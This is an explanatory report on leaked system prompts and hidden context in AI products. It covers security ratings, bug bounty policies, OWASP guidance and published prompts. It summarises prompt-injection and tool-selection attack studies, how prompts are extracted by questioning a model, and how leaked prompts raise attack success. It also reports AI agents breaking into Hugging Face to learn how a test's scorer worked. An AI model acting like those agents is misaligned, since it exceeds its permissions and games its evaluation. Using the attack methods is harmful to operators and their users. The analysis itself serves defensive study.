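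Some of CodeWall's other figures are also hard to reconcile. It describes the 57,000 accounts as "every employee on the platform", but says McKinsey has a little over 43,000 employees, so the accounts may include former staff. It also says Lilli handles more than 500,000 prompts a month. At 500,000 a month, even if Lilli had been running since January 2023 and had stored one answer for each prompt, the total would be about 38 million messages. CodeWall's figure of 46.5 million is possible if usage was higher or the count includes automatic messages, but nobody outside the two companies can check it.

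Later accounts also overstate what CodeWall said about the prompts. The Stack quotes Rajat Rai, a security director at the sports platform Dream11, as referring to "95 writable system prompts", and the Wharton article gives the same number. CodeWall reported 95 configurations across 12 types of model, including model settings as well as prompts. It lists these among its findings "beyond the database", so it is unclear how many of the 95 an intruder could have changed.

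CodeWall adds that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail". That depends on the operator, since many databases can record every change, and CodeWall does not show that McKinsey's database lacked such a record. CodeWall also warns that new instructions could have made Lilli ignore access controls, but this would apply only to controls written into the prompt.

CodeWall had a commercial reason to make the case sound dramatic, since it sells automated security testing and its post ends with an invitation to potential customers. Its founder, Paul Price, told the Financial Times that he was its only employee. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform* (2026), a commentary by someone not involved in the test, judges the flaw credible but says the claimed scope is "not fully evidenced". The same seems true of the claimed write access. McKinsey's confirmation and quick repair make a serious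 flaw very likely, but the only evidence that outsiders could have rewritten Lilli's prompts is CodeWall's own account.

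## What an attacker or competitor gains

A leaked file does harm only when someone uses it, and how much work that takes depends on what the file contains. An attacker can use a stolen key immediately, but one who learns the wording of a safety rule still has to find a way around it. A competitor who copies a client program still has to turn it into a product that people want.

### From a leak to harm

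An attacker who obtains a credential only has to use it before the owner revokes it. The damage depends on what the credential gives access to. A leaked prompt can do the same damage if it contains a key. In one scenario in SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a developer has put an API key in a system prompt or tool definition, and an attacker who extracts the text uses the key to access an outside service directly. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) makes the general point that a prompt's value to an attacker lies in the privileged information it contains, so the text itself may be harmless.

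Leaked rules and tool names can help someone target an attack. Many attacks on AI products use prompt injection, placing instructions in text the model will read so that it follows them instead of its operator's. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), attackers often don't know the system prompt and have to begin by studying how the system reacts. A leak lets them skip some of that work.

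An attack that uses leaked details can still fail. SecureFlag describes a support chatbot whose prompt contains internal codes for different classes of customer. An attacker who learns the code for premium customers can claim to be one, but this works only if the application accepts the claim without checking the customer's status in its own records. Leaked tool schemas give an attacker "concrete targets", but the attacker still has to get planted text into the model's input, the model has to make the tool call, and the harness has to allow it.

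*Just Ask* gives another example. If a prompt permits detailed answers in an educational context, an attacker who knows this can make up such a context. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how often such attacks succeed.

Knowing a product's capabilities and the company's plans is less directly useful. Knowing the capabilities can help an attacker choose a target, since an assistant that can issue refunds is worth more effort than one that only answers questions. Leaked product plans do only commercial harm, and only if a rival believes them and changes its own plans in response. Imitating the product takes the most additional work, because the copier has to connect the code to a model, maintain it and find customers.

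### How much knowledge changes the odds

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack on an assistant succeeds in 1 percent of attempts, and that a leaked prompt raises this to 5 percent. The attacker usually needs only one success. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Attempts | Chance of success without the leak | Chance of success with the leak |
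|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% |
| 40 | 33% | 87% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 500 | Above 99% | Above 99% |

The leak makes the largest difference at about 40 attempts, where it raises the attacker's chance of success by 54 percentage points. By 500 attempts the difference has almost disappeared, because an attacker without the leak is also nearly certain to succeed. The leak therefore matters most when attempts are few, costly or monitored.

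Suppose an attacker can try forever, but each failure carries a 10 percent chance that the operator notices and permanently blocks them. If p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, the chance of ever succeeding is p ÷ (1 − 0.9 × (1 − p)), which is about 9 percent without the leak and 34 percent with it. Monitoring is much less effective if the attacker can return with a new account.

Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, illustrated the same pattern with a pit covered by leaves. A trespasser may fall in once, but then he and anyone he tells will walk around it. Attackers can usually probe computer systems repeatedly and share what they learn, so Swire expected secrecy to protect software less well than it protects a military base. He added that a defender can recover some of the advantage by moving the pits between attacks.

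Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker can revise the instructions in response to the agent. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven AI agents on 1,024 web tasks in which an attacker had planted instructions. The original instructions succeeded on 0.49 to 4.00 percent of tasks. When the attacker could revise them, with up to 64 attempts per task, success rose to between 30.66 and 95.41 percent.

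For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the original rate of 0.49 percent per attempt would give 27 percent after 64 independent attempts, but the measured result was 65.23 percent. For Anthropic's Sonnet 5, the original 2.05 percent would give 73 percent, but the measured result was 30.66 percent. Attackers learn from their failures, which raises their chances, but nearly every attempt probably fails on some tasks. The formula for independent attempts is therefore a reasonable guide to when a leak matters, but not to the risk for a particular product.

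The same test shows that influencing a model isn't always enough to do damage. Attacks that only had to change Sonnet 5's answer succeeded in 40.57 percent of cases, compared with 7.90 percent for attacks that had to change something in the application. The drop was much smaller for other models, such as Kimi K2, where the figures were 97.00 and 91.41 percent.

### Attacks with and without the hidden text

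*QueryIPI* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison. It tested simulated versions of five coding assistants, built from leaked prompts and tool definitions and running on Claude 4 Sonnet. The attacker controlled the description of one outside tool, which a second model wrote and improved over several rounds. The goal was to make the assistant run a harmful command, whatever the user had asked for.

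The researchers ran this attack with the assistant's full internal prompt, with related prompts that were already public, and with no internal prompt. Each figure is the percentage of 100 test cases in which the assistant ran the command.

| Simulated assistant | No internal prompt | Related public prompts | Full internal prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 6 | 80 | 93 |
| Copilot | 34 | 85 | 70 |
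| Cline | 61 | 79 | 71 |
| Trae | 1 | 76 | 73 |
| Windsurf | 0 | 35 | 43 |
| Average | 20 | 71 | 70 |

Knowing the prompt raised the average attack success rate by 50 percentage points, with increases ranging from 10 points for Cline to 87 for Cursor. Cline is open source, so the model that wrote the attacks may have seen its prompt in training, though the study doesn't test this.

The related prompts worked as well as the exact ones, so an old copy may still be good enough after a company rewords its leaked prompt. For the same reason, a new leak may add little once similar prompts are public.

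The experiment probably overstates what an attacker loses by not having the prompt. Xie and colleagues designed their method around the prompt, and an attacker without it would presumably choose another. A simpler handwritten attack succeeded in 50 percent of cases on the same simulated assistants, although the earlier research that produced it had also obtained the assistants' prompts.

The results also depend on the model and the product. The researchers' strongest attack texts averaged 87 percent in simulation but 50 percent on the real assistants. They did not repeat the real-world test without the prompts, so the effect of a leak on the real products is unknown. When they gave the simulated assistants other models, the average fell to 26 percent. In every case, the attacker also had to get the malicious tool connected to the assistant first.

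A second comparison found a smaller effect. *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) studied a seller who rewrites a tool's name and description so that AI agents choose it over equally good competitors. With five suitable tools available, an agent would choose each about 20 percent of the time. A seller who could see the competing tools and a sample of users' requests raised their own tool's share to about 80 percent. A seller who could see neither still reached about 60 percent, so most of the gain did not require inside knowledge. These figures appear to come from DeepSeek Chat, the most susceptible of the six models in the study.

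Using the same promotional text for every tool worked better than the tailored descriptions on five of the six models. For Grok 3 Mini, it raised the selection rate to 89.5 percent, compared with 50.7 percent for the tailored descriptions. An attacker gains little from a leaked tool list where generic text works this well.

Two other results support this. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (2025) developed an attack on a stand-in model and then used it against GPT-4o, where it succeeded in 96.43 percent of cases on one test. Xie and colleagues object that this attack relies on a way of retrieving tools that realistic coding assistants don't use. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) measured how much it helps an attacker to know the user's name and the model's name. Correct names raised attack success by 4.1 percent,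 and wrong guesses lowered it slightly.

The comparison by Li and colleagues is less useful here because the wording of their attack also changed. Together, the studies suggest that knowing the hidden text helps an attacker most when the attack has to compete with a long set of instructions, as in the coding assistants, and less when it only has to make one option look attractive.

### Would probing reveal it anyway?

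A leaked file may save an attacker only a few minutes, because questioning the product may reveal much of the same information. *Just Ask* needed fewer than five turns on average to get an extraction from closed models, although it judged most extractions by how well they agreed with each other, not against the true prompts. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* cites a study by Ogundoyin and colleagues of 14,904 custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that outsiders set up with their own instructions), which found 92.2 percent of them vulnerable to prompt extraction.

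Some of this probing also looks like normal use. *PromptKeeper* (2024) counts questions about what an assistant can do as a way to extract its prompt, but honest users ask them too, so an operator can't treat each one as an attack.

The argument for taking leaks seriously is that they can spare an attacker the probing that takes time and gives the operator a chance to notice. Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, describes attackers who first map an assistant's tools, permissions and refusals. Each question may look harmless, but the series can reveal what they are doing. Meiri works for Akamai, which was about to sell a detector for this behaviour, and gives no figures for how often it works. SecureFlag recommends limiting how quickly someone can send requests, to give the operator more time to react.

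According to *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), repeated queries can together provide evidence of an attack, even if each is weak evidence alone. But a direct request may succeed in a single turn, before there is any pattern to detect, and an attacker's later questions don't have to resemble the earlier ones.

How much a leak helps an attacker therefore depends on how many messages they would otherwise need to learn the prompt. In the invented example, suppose the operator blocks an attacker after 20 suspicious messages. With a leaked prompt, all 20 can go into the attack, for a 64 percent chance of success. An attacker who uses five messages to learn the prompt has 15 left, for a 54 percent chance. If learning the prompt takes 15 messages, the remaining five give only a 23 percent chance, hardly better than the 18 percent chance of attacking without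 knowing the prompt.

Many products are probably close to the five-message case, which favours the objection. Exceptions include the support assistant whose system prompt Quarkslab's testers never obtained. Questioning a model also can't reveal the code of a permission check.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that full public disclosure of a flaw in ordinary software made attacks start earlier and reach more of the possible targets, but the total volume of attacks stayed the same. A leaked prompt isn't itself a flaw, so the result may not carry over. If it does, a leak would mostly give attackers a head start, which matters a lot if the company needs that time to fix a weak permission check.

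### What a competitor can copy

A leak can seriously harm a company's business without making its product less safe. In *Swire on Disclosure, Redux*, Shostack quotes a later paper by Swire that treats the assessments of how disclosure affects security and how it affects competition as "largely independent."

Products that consist mainly of a prompt have the most to lose. *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024) observes that system prompts are what make many applications in the GPT Store, OpenAI's marketplace for custom GPTs, unique, and that a competitor could clone these applications with a leaked prompt. The competitor can already use the same model through OpenAI, so the prompt may be the only missing part.

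A competitor with the leaked source of Claude Code could study how it manages memory or compresses a long conversation, then build something similar. That could save months of experiments, especially for a small company without a mature harness of its own. But the competitor would still have to use another model or pay Anthropic for access to Claude.

The prompts might also need rewriting for a different model, as OpenAI's separate Codex prompts suggest. In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, the attack text that succeeded 85 percent of the time against a simulated Copilot running Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded at most 1 percent of the time with any of three other models. Attack text isn't the same as a product's instructions, but how well either works depends on the model.

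The code also doesn't include the data behind its design. For example, it shows that Claude Code writes summaries of up to 20,000 tokens, but not whether Anthropic tried 10,000 and found that users complained. Anthropic can keep learning from its users' sessions, while a competitor has only a copy that becomes outdated. A leak doesn't give users a reason to switch to the competitor, such as a lower price or a better model.

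### AI agents that want to know the rules

AI agents also look for this kind of material. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the software that graded the test, rather than by stealing answers. Cotra said in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that the agents kept coordinating after they had found the answers. The agents had wrongly concluded from a public paper about the test that the scorer would check how they obtained their results. The report's account of the motive is a judgement, because the investigators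 relied heavily on often-unreliable AI agents to analyse the records. Still, it suggests that an agent may attack another company's systems to learn the settings of its own test.

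## Why security teams rate these leaks as minor

When a security team receives a report of a flaw, it decides how urgent the flaw is and often whether to pay the person who found it. This process, called triage, depends mainly on the flaw's direct effect on confidentiality (who can read information), integrity (who can change it) and availability (whether the system keeps running). Reading a system prompt doesn't change or stop anything, so the only possible loss is of confidentiality, and companies disagree about whether the prompt was confidential to begin with.

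### How a leaked prompt scores 5.3

CVSS, the scale behind the scores for the Claude Code flaws, turns these judgements into a number from 0 to 10. Suppose that anyone on the internet can read an assistant's system prompt without an account, and that the prompt contains no credentials. Under version 3.1 of the scale, an analyst chooses a value for each property of the flaw, and each value has a fixed weight:

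| Property | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker has to be | Anywhere on the network | 0.85 |
| Difficulty of the attack | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges the attacker needs | None | 0.85 |
| Help needed from another user | None | 0.85 |
| Loss of confidentiality | Low | 0.22 |
| Loss of integrity | None | 0 |
| Loss of availability | None | 0 |

The weights for the attacker's position, difficulty, privileges and outside help measure how easy the flaw is to exploit:

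8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

The weights for the losses measure the damage:

6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) × (1 − 0)) ≈ 1.41

These formulas apply when the damage stays within the system that has the flaw. Adding the two results and rounding up to one decimal place gives a base score of 5.3, which is in the medium range of 4.0 to 6.9. Only about a quarter of this score comes from the harm of reading the prompt, and the rest comes from how easily an outsider can reach it.

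The analyst has to decide whether the loss of confidentiality is low or high. CVSS reserves "high" for flaws that expose everything in the system, or for information that does direct and serious harm, such as an administrator's password. Small changes to the example can move the score a long way:

| Change to the example | Score |
|---|---|
| The operator never meant the prompt to be confidential | 0, none |
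| The reader needs an ordinary user account | 4.3, medium |
| The prompt contains a key that does serious harm | 7.5, high |
| Outsiders can also rewrite the prompt, with serious effects | 8.2, high |

A leak can score zero because the 5.3 score assumes that the operator wanted to keep the prompt confidential. If the operator didn't, the leak causes no loss of confidentiality.

A source map is harder to score because it can expose all of a client's original source, but customers already had the same program in minified form. Two analysts could reasonably score the same file 7.5 and 5.3, depending on whether they rate the loss as high or low.

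### Later attacks and small disclosures

The base score covers only what an analyst is confident an attacker can achieve with the flaw. If a leaked prompt would make a prompt injection easier, the score doesn't rise unless somebody can show that the injection works. Xie and colleagues found that this omitted effect can be large in simulated coding assistants.

Leaving the injection's damage out of the leak's score makes sense because the injection is a separate flaw with its own score, and including its damage in both would count the same harm twice. But this only works if somebody has found and reported the injection. If the leak is reported first, the security team has a single medium finding and no record yet of the serious one.

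Small disclosures can also add up. Suppose an attack requires the right combination of database type, tool name and staff role, and there are four possible databases, ten tools and five roles, for a total of 200 combinations. On its own, a prompt that reveals the database leaves 50 combinations, an error message that reveals the tool leaves 20, and a help page that reveals the role leaves 40. All three together leave one. A team that rates each disclosure separately would still record three minor findings.

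CVSS allows an analyst to score a chain of flaws together. In its bug bounty policy of 7 May 2026, Anthropic asks researchers to report one flaw at a time unless they need to chain several to demonstrate the impact. In both cases, somebody first has to notice that the flaws can be chained, which is harder when different people report them months apart.

An operator can also adjust the score to its own circumstances. If it declares confidentiality especially important for the system, the score for the prompt in the example rises from 5.3 to 6.1, which is still medium.

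None of these calculations include commercial harm, so a client that reveals an unreleased product doesn't score higher for it, even if the company wanted to keep the product secret from competitors.

### What companies pay for

Microsoft has the clearest rule of the large AI companies. It states in its severity list for AI systems that extracting a service's system prompt, "by interacting with the service or otherwise, is not considered to be a vulnerability". Microsoft rates the theft of confidential model weights as critical, the highest level, and the extraction of another user's confidential input as important, the next level down. The rating depends on whose text an attacker extracts, even though much the same technique might work for both a system prompt and another user's message.

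The words "or otherwise" extend Microsoft's rule to leaks that don't come from questioning a chatbot. However, Microsoft assesses an exposed storage account under its ordinary rules for information disclosure. If an open database leaked a prompt along with customers' chats, the leak would presumably count as a vulnerability because of the chats, not the prompt.

Microsoft's rewards follow the same ratings. At the end of 2024, its bounty program for Copilot paid $4,000 to $30,000 for critical and important flaws and nothing for moderate or low ones. The program excluded cases where the model "supposedly" leaks its prompt, which makes sense because models can invent one. It also excluded debug pages and reverse-engineered minified JavaScript. The JavaScript exclusion comes close to covering client code exposed through a source map, although the rules don't name source maps.

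Under its older rule, Google accepted reports of prompt extraction only when the extracted text included sensitive information (Google 2023), and its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* contained the same condition in early 2025. Under those rules, rewards ranged from a mention in a hall of fame to $13,337, depending on how probable an attack was and how much it could harm users through privacy violations, financial loss or other damage. A leaked prompt without sensitive information mostly harms the company that wrote it, so it would have scored poorly even without that condition.

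Google has since moved AI reports to a separate program, announced in October 2025 in *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025). According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the program excludes prompt injections and jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety rules) because Google regards them as content problems, but it covers attacks that modify a victim's account, leak sensitive information or steal a model's parameters. Google therefore seems to pay for an attack's effect rather than its method. The article doesn't mention system prompts, so it is unclear whether the condition about sensitive information still applies.

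OpenAI's security program had a similar test in November 2025. It excluded anything concerning the content of prompts and responses unless it had "an additional directly verifiable security impact" on a service the program covered. Getting a model to pretend to reveal secrets didn't qualify. OpenAI paid nothing for findings it rated as informational, so an extracted prompt with no further consequences would almost certainly have earned nothing.

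In March, OpenAI (2026) introduced a second bounty for safety problems that don't count as security vulnerabilities. It accepts model answers that reveal proprietary information about reasoning, as well as flaws that expose other proprietary information, but OpenAI doesn't say whether a system prompt counts as proprietary information. OpenAI publishes Codex prompts but encrypts the model's reasoning before the Codex client stores it, which suggests it worries more about the reasoning.

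Anthropic's policy covers flaws in its infrastructure and code, and excludes "issues related to model content and responses". It doesn't mention system prompts or source maps, though it dates from five weeks after the Claude Code leak. The exclusion probably covers a prompt that the model recites, while a source map in a public package looks more like a code problem. Anthropic does discuss bypasses of Claude Code's permission dialog, and was trying to fix them as a group. These bypasses let an attacker run commands, so it makes sense that they get more attention than readable instructions.

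Mozilla runs an independent bounty program, 0DIN, which buys reports of flaws in many companies' models. 0DIN's *Program Scope* listed these rewards in June 2026:

| Type of flaw | Reward |
|---|---|
| Disclosure of weights and architecture | $15,000 |
| Manipulation of content | $5,000 |
| Escape from the sandbox where a model runs code | $2,500 |
| Bypass of safety rules | $500–$1,000 |
| Prompt extraction | $100 |

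0DIN offers $100 for a system prompt and 150 times as much for model weights. Its list marks prompt extraction "N/A" for every model, including a general entry for other models. 0DIN doesn't explain the label, but it probably means that nobody can currently collect the reward. The entry for Cohere's Command R also links to Cohere's public documentation about preambles, another name for system prompts.

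These rules show what companies will pay outsiders to report, which differs from what they want to keep private. Anthropic called the Claude Code leak a packaging issue rather than a security breach, yet it used copyright law to get thousands of copies removed. The two responses could be consistent, because a leak can do little damage to a company's security and a lot to its business.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

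The best argument for a low rating dates from 1883, when the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not depend on keeping its design secret, and that it should cause no trouble if the enemy captured it. Only the key should have to stay secret. Many people know a design and replacing it takes years, but users can quickly change a stolen key.

By this standard, a system prompt is part of the design. The operator uses the same text for many customers, and the model can repeat it to any of them. If someone can do damage just by reading it, the operator's mistake was to depend on nobody reading it. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, takes this view in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*. It says developers should not treat the prompt as a secret or use it as a security control, and that the real risk comes from underlying faults, such as storing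 a password in the prompt or leaving the model to decide who may do what.

One of OWASP's examples shows where the argument works. A bank's chatbot has a prompt that limits each customer to $5,000 of transactions a day. If the bank's payment system enforces the limit, a customer who reads the prompt learns only a number that the bank could have published in its terms. If only the prompt enforces it, a customer can try to persuade the model to approve more. OWASP writes that knowing the limit lets attackers bypass it, but this is true only if the payment system doesn't enforce it. In that case the bank would be vulnerable even without the leak, because a customer could discover the limit just by asking to transfer $6,000.

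The principle doesn't apply to every leak. Keys must still be kept secret, including any credential that a company has put in its system prompt. The rest of the system must also be strong, as a good cipher is even against people who have studied it for years. A rule that exists only in a prompt can fail even against somebody who has never seen it.

Kerckhoffs's principle is good advice for designing a product, but it is a weaker reason to dismiss a report about an existing one. A company may have relied on a secret prompt where it needed a permission check. Until it adds the check, the secrecy provides some of the product's protection, and a leak removes that protection. The security team should then record the missing check as the flaw and score that, which could produce a much higher number than 5.3. If the team closes the report because "prompts aren't secret", the check will still be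 missing.

A system prompt would make a poor key, even if the operator changed it after every leak, because an old copy may still help an attacker. A useful key has to stop working completely when its owner replaces it.

Some rules are also difficult to enforce outside a model. Ordinary code can compare a payment with a limit, but it can't reliably tell whether an answer contains personal medical advice. Secrecy may be a little more useful for such rules because the alternatives are imperfect too. That would be a reason to rate each leak by the rules in the prompt instead of applying a single policy to all system prompts.

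### From System Prompt Leakage to Hidden Context Exposure

OWASP's list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models changed its treatment of these leaks this year. OWASP (2026) dates the new edition to 3 August. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an analysis by a company that sells security testing, describes the changes in most detail:

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
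|---|---|---|
| Name | System Prompt Leakage | Hidden Context Exposure |
| Material covered | The system prompt | Also tool schemas, retrieved policy text, developer instructions and anything else the user can't see in the context window |
| Rank | 7 | 8 |
| Severity | No range given | From informational to critical |
| Basis of the ranking | Community vote | Community vote (three quarters) and incident data (one quarter) |

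The wider scope fits what testers find in practice. Quarkslab's test exposed hidden context but not the system prompt itself, so the old name would hardly have described the result.

Invicti reports that OWASP treats exposure as a risk amplifier and reserves "critical" for disclosures that can lead to an attacker running commands on a system or taking large amounts of data. The CVSS base score measures the disclosure itself and leaves out these later attacks, so the same leaked prompt could score 5.3 under CVSS and count as critical for OWASP.

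The risk may have dropped from seventh to eighth place because other problems became more urgent, rather than because OWASP takes it less seriously. Unbounded consumption (attacks that run up computing costs) and misinformation both moved ahead of it, while improper handling of a model's output fell behind it. The ranking is relative, so it doesn't measure how much harm each risk causes.

Steve Wilson, founder of the OWASP list, said the project tested its community's expertise against thousands of real incidents (OWASP, 2026). According to Invicti, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, and 6,639 of them (86 percent) had enough detail to classify.

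Some risks ranked very differently in the vote and in the incident data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection came first in the vote but would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to stop injections, so fewer successful ones reach the databases. Misinformation ranked low in the vote and high in the incident data.

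The published weights don't fully explain the final order. If OWASP had averaged ranks, prompt injection would have scored at least 3.5 (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11). Sensitive information disclosure, which apparently placed second in both the vote and the incidents, would have scored 2 and come first. Prompt injection came first instead, so OWASP must have averaged something other than ranks, such as shares of the vote, or adjusted the result by judgement. Neither Invicti nor Infosecurity Magazine reports where Hidden Context Exposure placed in the vote and the incidents separately, so it's unclear which of them put it eighth.

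The databases may also undercount these leaks, because a company that doesn't regard prompt extraction as a vulnerability has little reason to create an entry for it. This is an inference from the companies' rules, and nobody seems to have measured the effect. If it's right, the low ratings help keep the number of recorded incidents low, which then seems to confirm the ratings.

OWASP's central advice did not change between the editions. In 2025, it told developers to keep credentials out of prompts and to enforce permissions outside the model. In the 2026 edition, as quoted by Invicti, it tells them to assume that "hidden context is discoverable". According to SecureFlag's summary, the new entry also places the risk in the underlying faults rather than in a prompt's wording. OWASP has widened the category and recognized that its worst cases can be critical, but it still doesn't consider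 it serious if someone merely reads an ordinary system prompt.

### Weights come first

AI companies and their advisers have built much of their security planning around model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organization RAND, identified 38 ways to attack a company's weights and proposed five levels of protection against increasingly capable thieves. RAND concentrated on weights because they combine the results of expensive computing, data and research. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published the same month, also defined its security levels by how well they protected weights from theft.

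Those documents are now more than two years old, but the newer reward and severity lists keep the same priority. Microsoft rates the theft of confidential weights as critical and doesn't count prompt extraction as a vulnerability, and 0DIN's prices reflect the same view. This order is sensible because somebody with stolen weights can run the model on their own computers, without the original harness, monitoring or permission checks, and the company can't revoke the copy.

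This ranking becomes a problem if a company plans only for the items at the top. A security level written for servers that hold model weights doesn't specify who should check a public package for a source map. Companies may neglect these checks because they concentrate on protecting weights. This is an inference, but the mistakes behind the leaks were often simple compared with the attacks that RAND wanted companies to resist.

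Reward programs also have practical reasons to exclude prompt extraction. OpenAI says that safety problems in a model's behaviour don't suit a bug bounty because they aren't "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives similar reasons for excluding jailbreaks. Jailbreaks usually affect only the attacker's own session, their number may be endless, and it's hard to decide whether two reports describe the same one. Neither company was writing about system prompts, but the same reasoning applies because many differently worded questions can extract the same prompt, and a company that blocked one would soon receive another.

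Google's reviewers also had trouble reproducing reports. A model can give different answers to the same question, so a reviewer who fails to repeat a result can't tell whether the report is wrong or the flaw appears only rarely. This gives Google a reason to favour flaws with a result that reviewers can verify, such as a change to somebody else's account. Google still acted on some of the AI reports. It received over 140 about its generative AI products in the program's first year, and about one in six led to a fix or other protection, which was close to the rate for its other products.

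The last likely reason is that security teams aren't responsible for much of this material. Google notes that operators configure generative AI largely in ordinary language, which makes it harder to define a valid bug. A product manager can rewrite a system prompt without touching code, so the change may never go through code review. Build files usually belong to release engineers, whose main concern is whether the program works.

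No survey shows how many companies lack someone responsible for the security of prompts and build files, so this remains an inference from individual cases, such as the xAI key that GitGuardian found and Claude Code's source map. The published accounts of those two cases don't identify anyone whose job was to look for such mistakes. An outsider who reports a leaked prompt may also fail to reach anyone responsible for it, because a bounty program can reject the report without passing it to the people who wrote the prompt.

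## Publishing the instructions instead of hiding them

A company that publishes its system prompt doesn't have to worry about it leaking. Anthropic and xAI publish prompts for their chatbots. OpenAI and Google go further by making their coding assistants, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, open source. But each company leaves out part of what its models read. A published prompt is also useful to outsiders only if it matches the one in use.

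### What the companies publish and leave out

Anthropic announced in August 2024 that it would post the system prompts of Claude's web and mobile apps, with different prompts for its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, according to Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes*. Anthropic's *System prompts* now explains that, for current models, the company publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats, including those with web search on, use versions that Anthropic doesn't publish. An apparently older copy of *System prompts* lacks this warning, so its readers could easily have assumed the published text was complete.

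The missing versions matter because a model that searches the web needs a schema for the search tool, and probably rules about when to search and how to use the results. A prompt for chats without web search can omit these. The published prompts also don't apply to the API, the service through which other companies build products on Claude. Those companies normally write their own prompts, so their customers can't learn from Anthropic's page what instructions the model received.

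xAI keeps a public GitHub repository of prompts for the Grok chat assistant and for the bot that answers users on X. The files also cover features such as the summaries that Grok writes after a long search, according to SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*. They are templates, which can contain blanks and conditions that software fills in for each request. An outsider can read every branch of a template but can't tell which one applied in a particular conversation, or what went into the blanks.

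An open-source harness reveals more than a published prompt because it includes the tool schemas and the code that checks permissions. Readers can see whether the code enforces a rule or the rule appears only in the prompt. Rombaut tied each claim about the thirteen open-source agents he studied to a file and line number in a fixed version of the code, so anyone can check it. He couldn't do that for Claude Code, Cursor's AI backend or Windsurf.

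Even an open harness doesn't contain everything that affects the product's behavior. OpenAI's server, for example, adds a message to Codex requests. Companies can also send a risky request to a different model before the model runs, or block an answer afterward. These steps happen on their servers, so they don't have to appear in the prompt or the client.

### The changes to Grok's prompt

xAI started its public repository after an embarrassing failure. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" on X in replies to people who hadn't asked about it. The company blamed an "unauthorized" change and said it would publish Grok's system prompts from then on, according to techyes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*.

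This episode is a good argument for publishing system prompts. Users could see that Grok was behaving strangely, but they had no official copy of its prompt to check for a new instruction. With a dated public record, outsiders can compare today's prompt with last week's and ask the company to explain any changes. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes xAI as saying that it doesn't protect its prompts because users should be able to see what it asks Grok to do.

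Two months later, after Grok had posted antisemitic remarks, xAI blamed a prompt that included the words "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison reported that this text did not appear in the history of the published prompts. xAI was updating the repository by hand, and he recommended that it publish each new prompt automatically when it goes into use.

Updating the published prompts by hand is a particularly poor safeguard against unauthorized changes, the problem that led xAI to publish them, because someone who changes a prompt without permission is unlikely to add the change to the public record. Automatic publication would reveal any change made through the normal release system, but not one made elsewhere on the company's servers.

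Even a public, accurate prompt may not explain what a model does. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation of two problems with Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, the model searched the internet and found a viral meme in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what xAI or Elon Musk had said, because it reasoned that it should agree with the company. By xAI's account, both problems came from the model's reasoning and searches, so readers might have found no bad instruction in the prompt. xAI then changed the prompts and posted the details on GitHub, so outsiders could at least see the attempted fix.

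xAI published some of its prompts but still exposed others by accident. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reports that Grok's website revealed the instructions for characters including a therapist, a romantic companion and a persona told to convince users of conspiracy theories. Someone who confides in a "therapist" or argues with a conspiracy theorist has an unusually strong interest in knowing what the company told the character to do.

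### Is a leaked copy real?

When a company publishes its system prompt, outsiders can compare a leaked one with it, but the comparison can easily mislead them. Suppose somebody posts a text and says it is the system prompt of Claude Opus 5. Half of it matches the version Anthropic publishes, and the other half describes tools and rules that are not on the company's page.

If half of a supposed leak matches the prompt Anthropic publishes, that is weak evidence that the rest is real, because anyone could have copied the matching half and made up the other. The extra text isn't evidence of forgery either, because it could come from a chat with web search on, for which Anthropic publishes no prompt. It could also include text that the app added for one user, such as saved preferences, which the poster mistook for Anthropic's instructions.

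Anthropic lists several dated prompts for some models, so a leaked copy can be genuine but out of date. If the leak contains a rule that the current official prompt lacks, Anthropic may have removed the rule, moved it to an unpublished version or never written it. A reader can start to find out which by comparing the leak with every dated prompt for that model.

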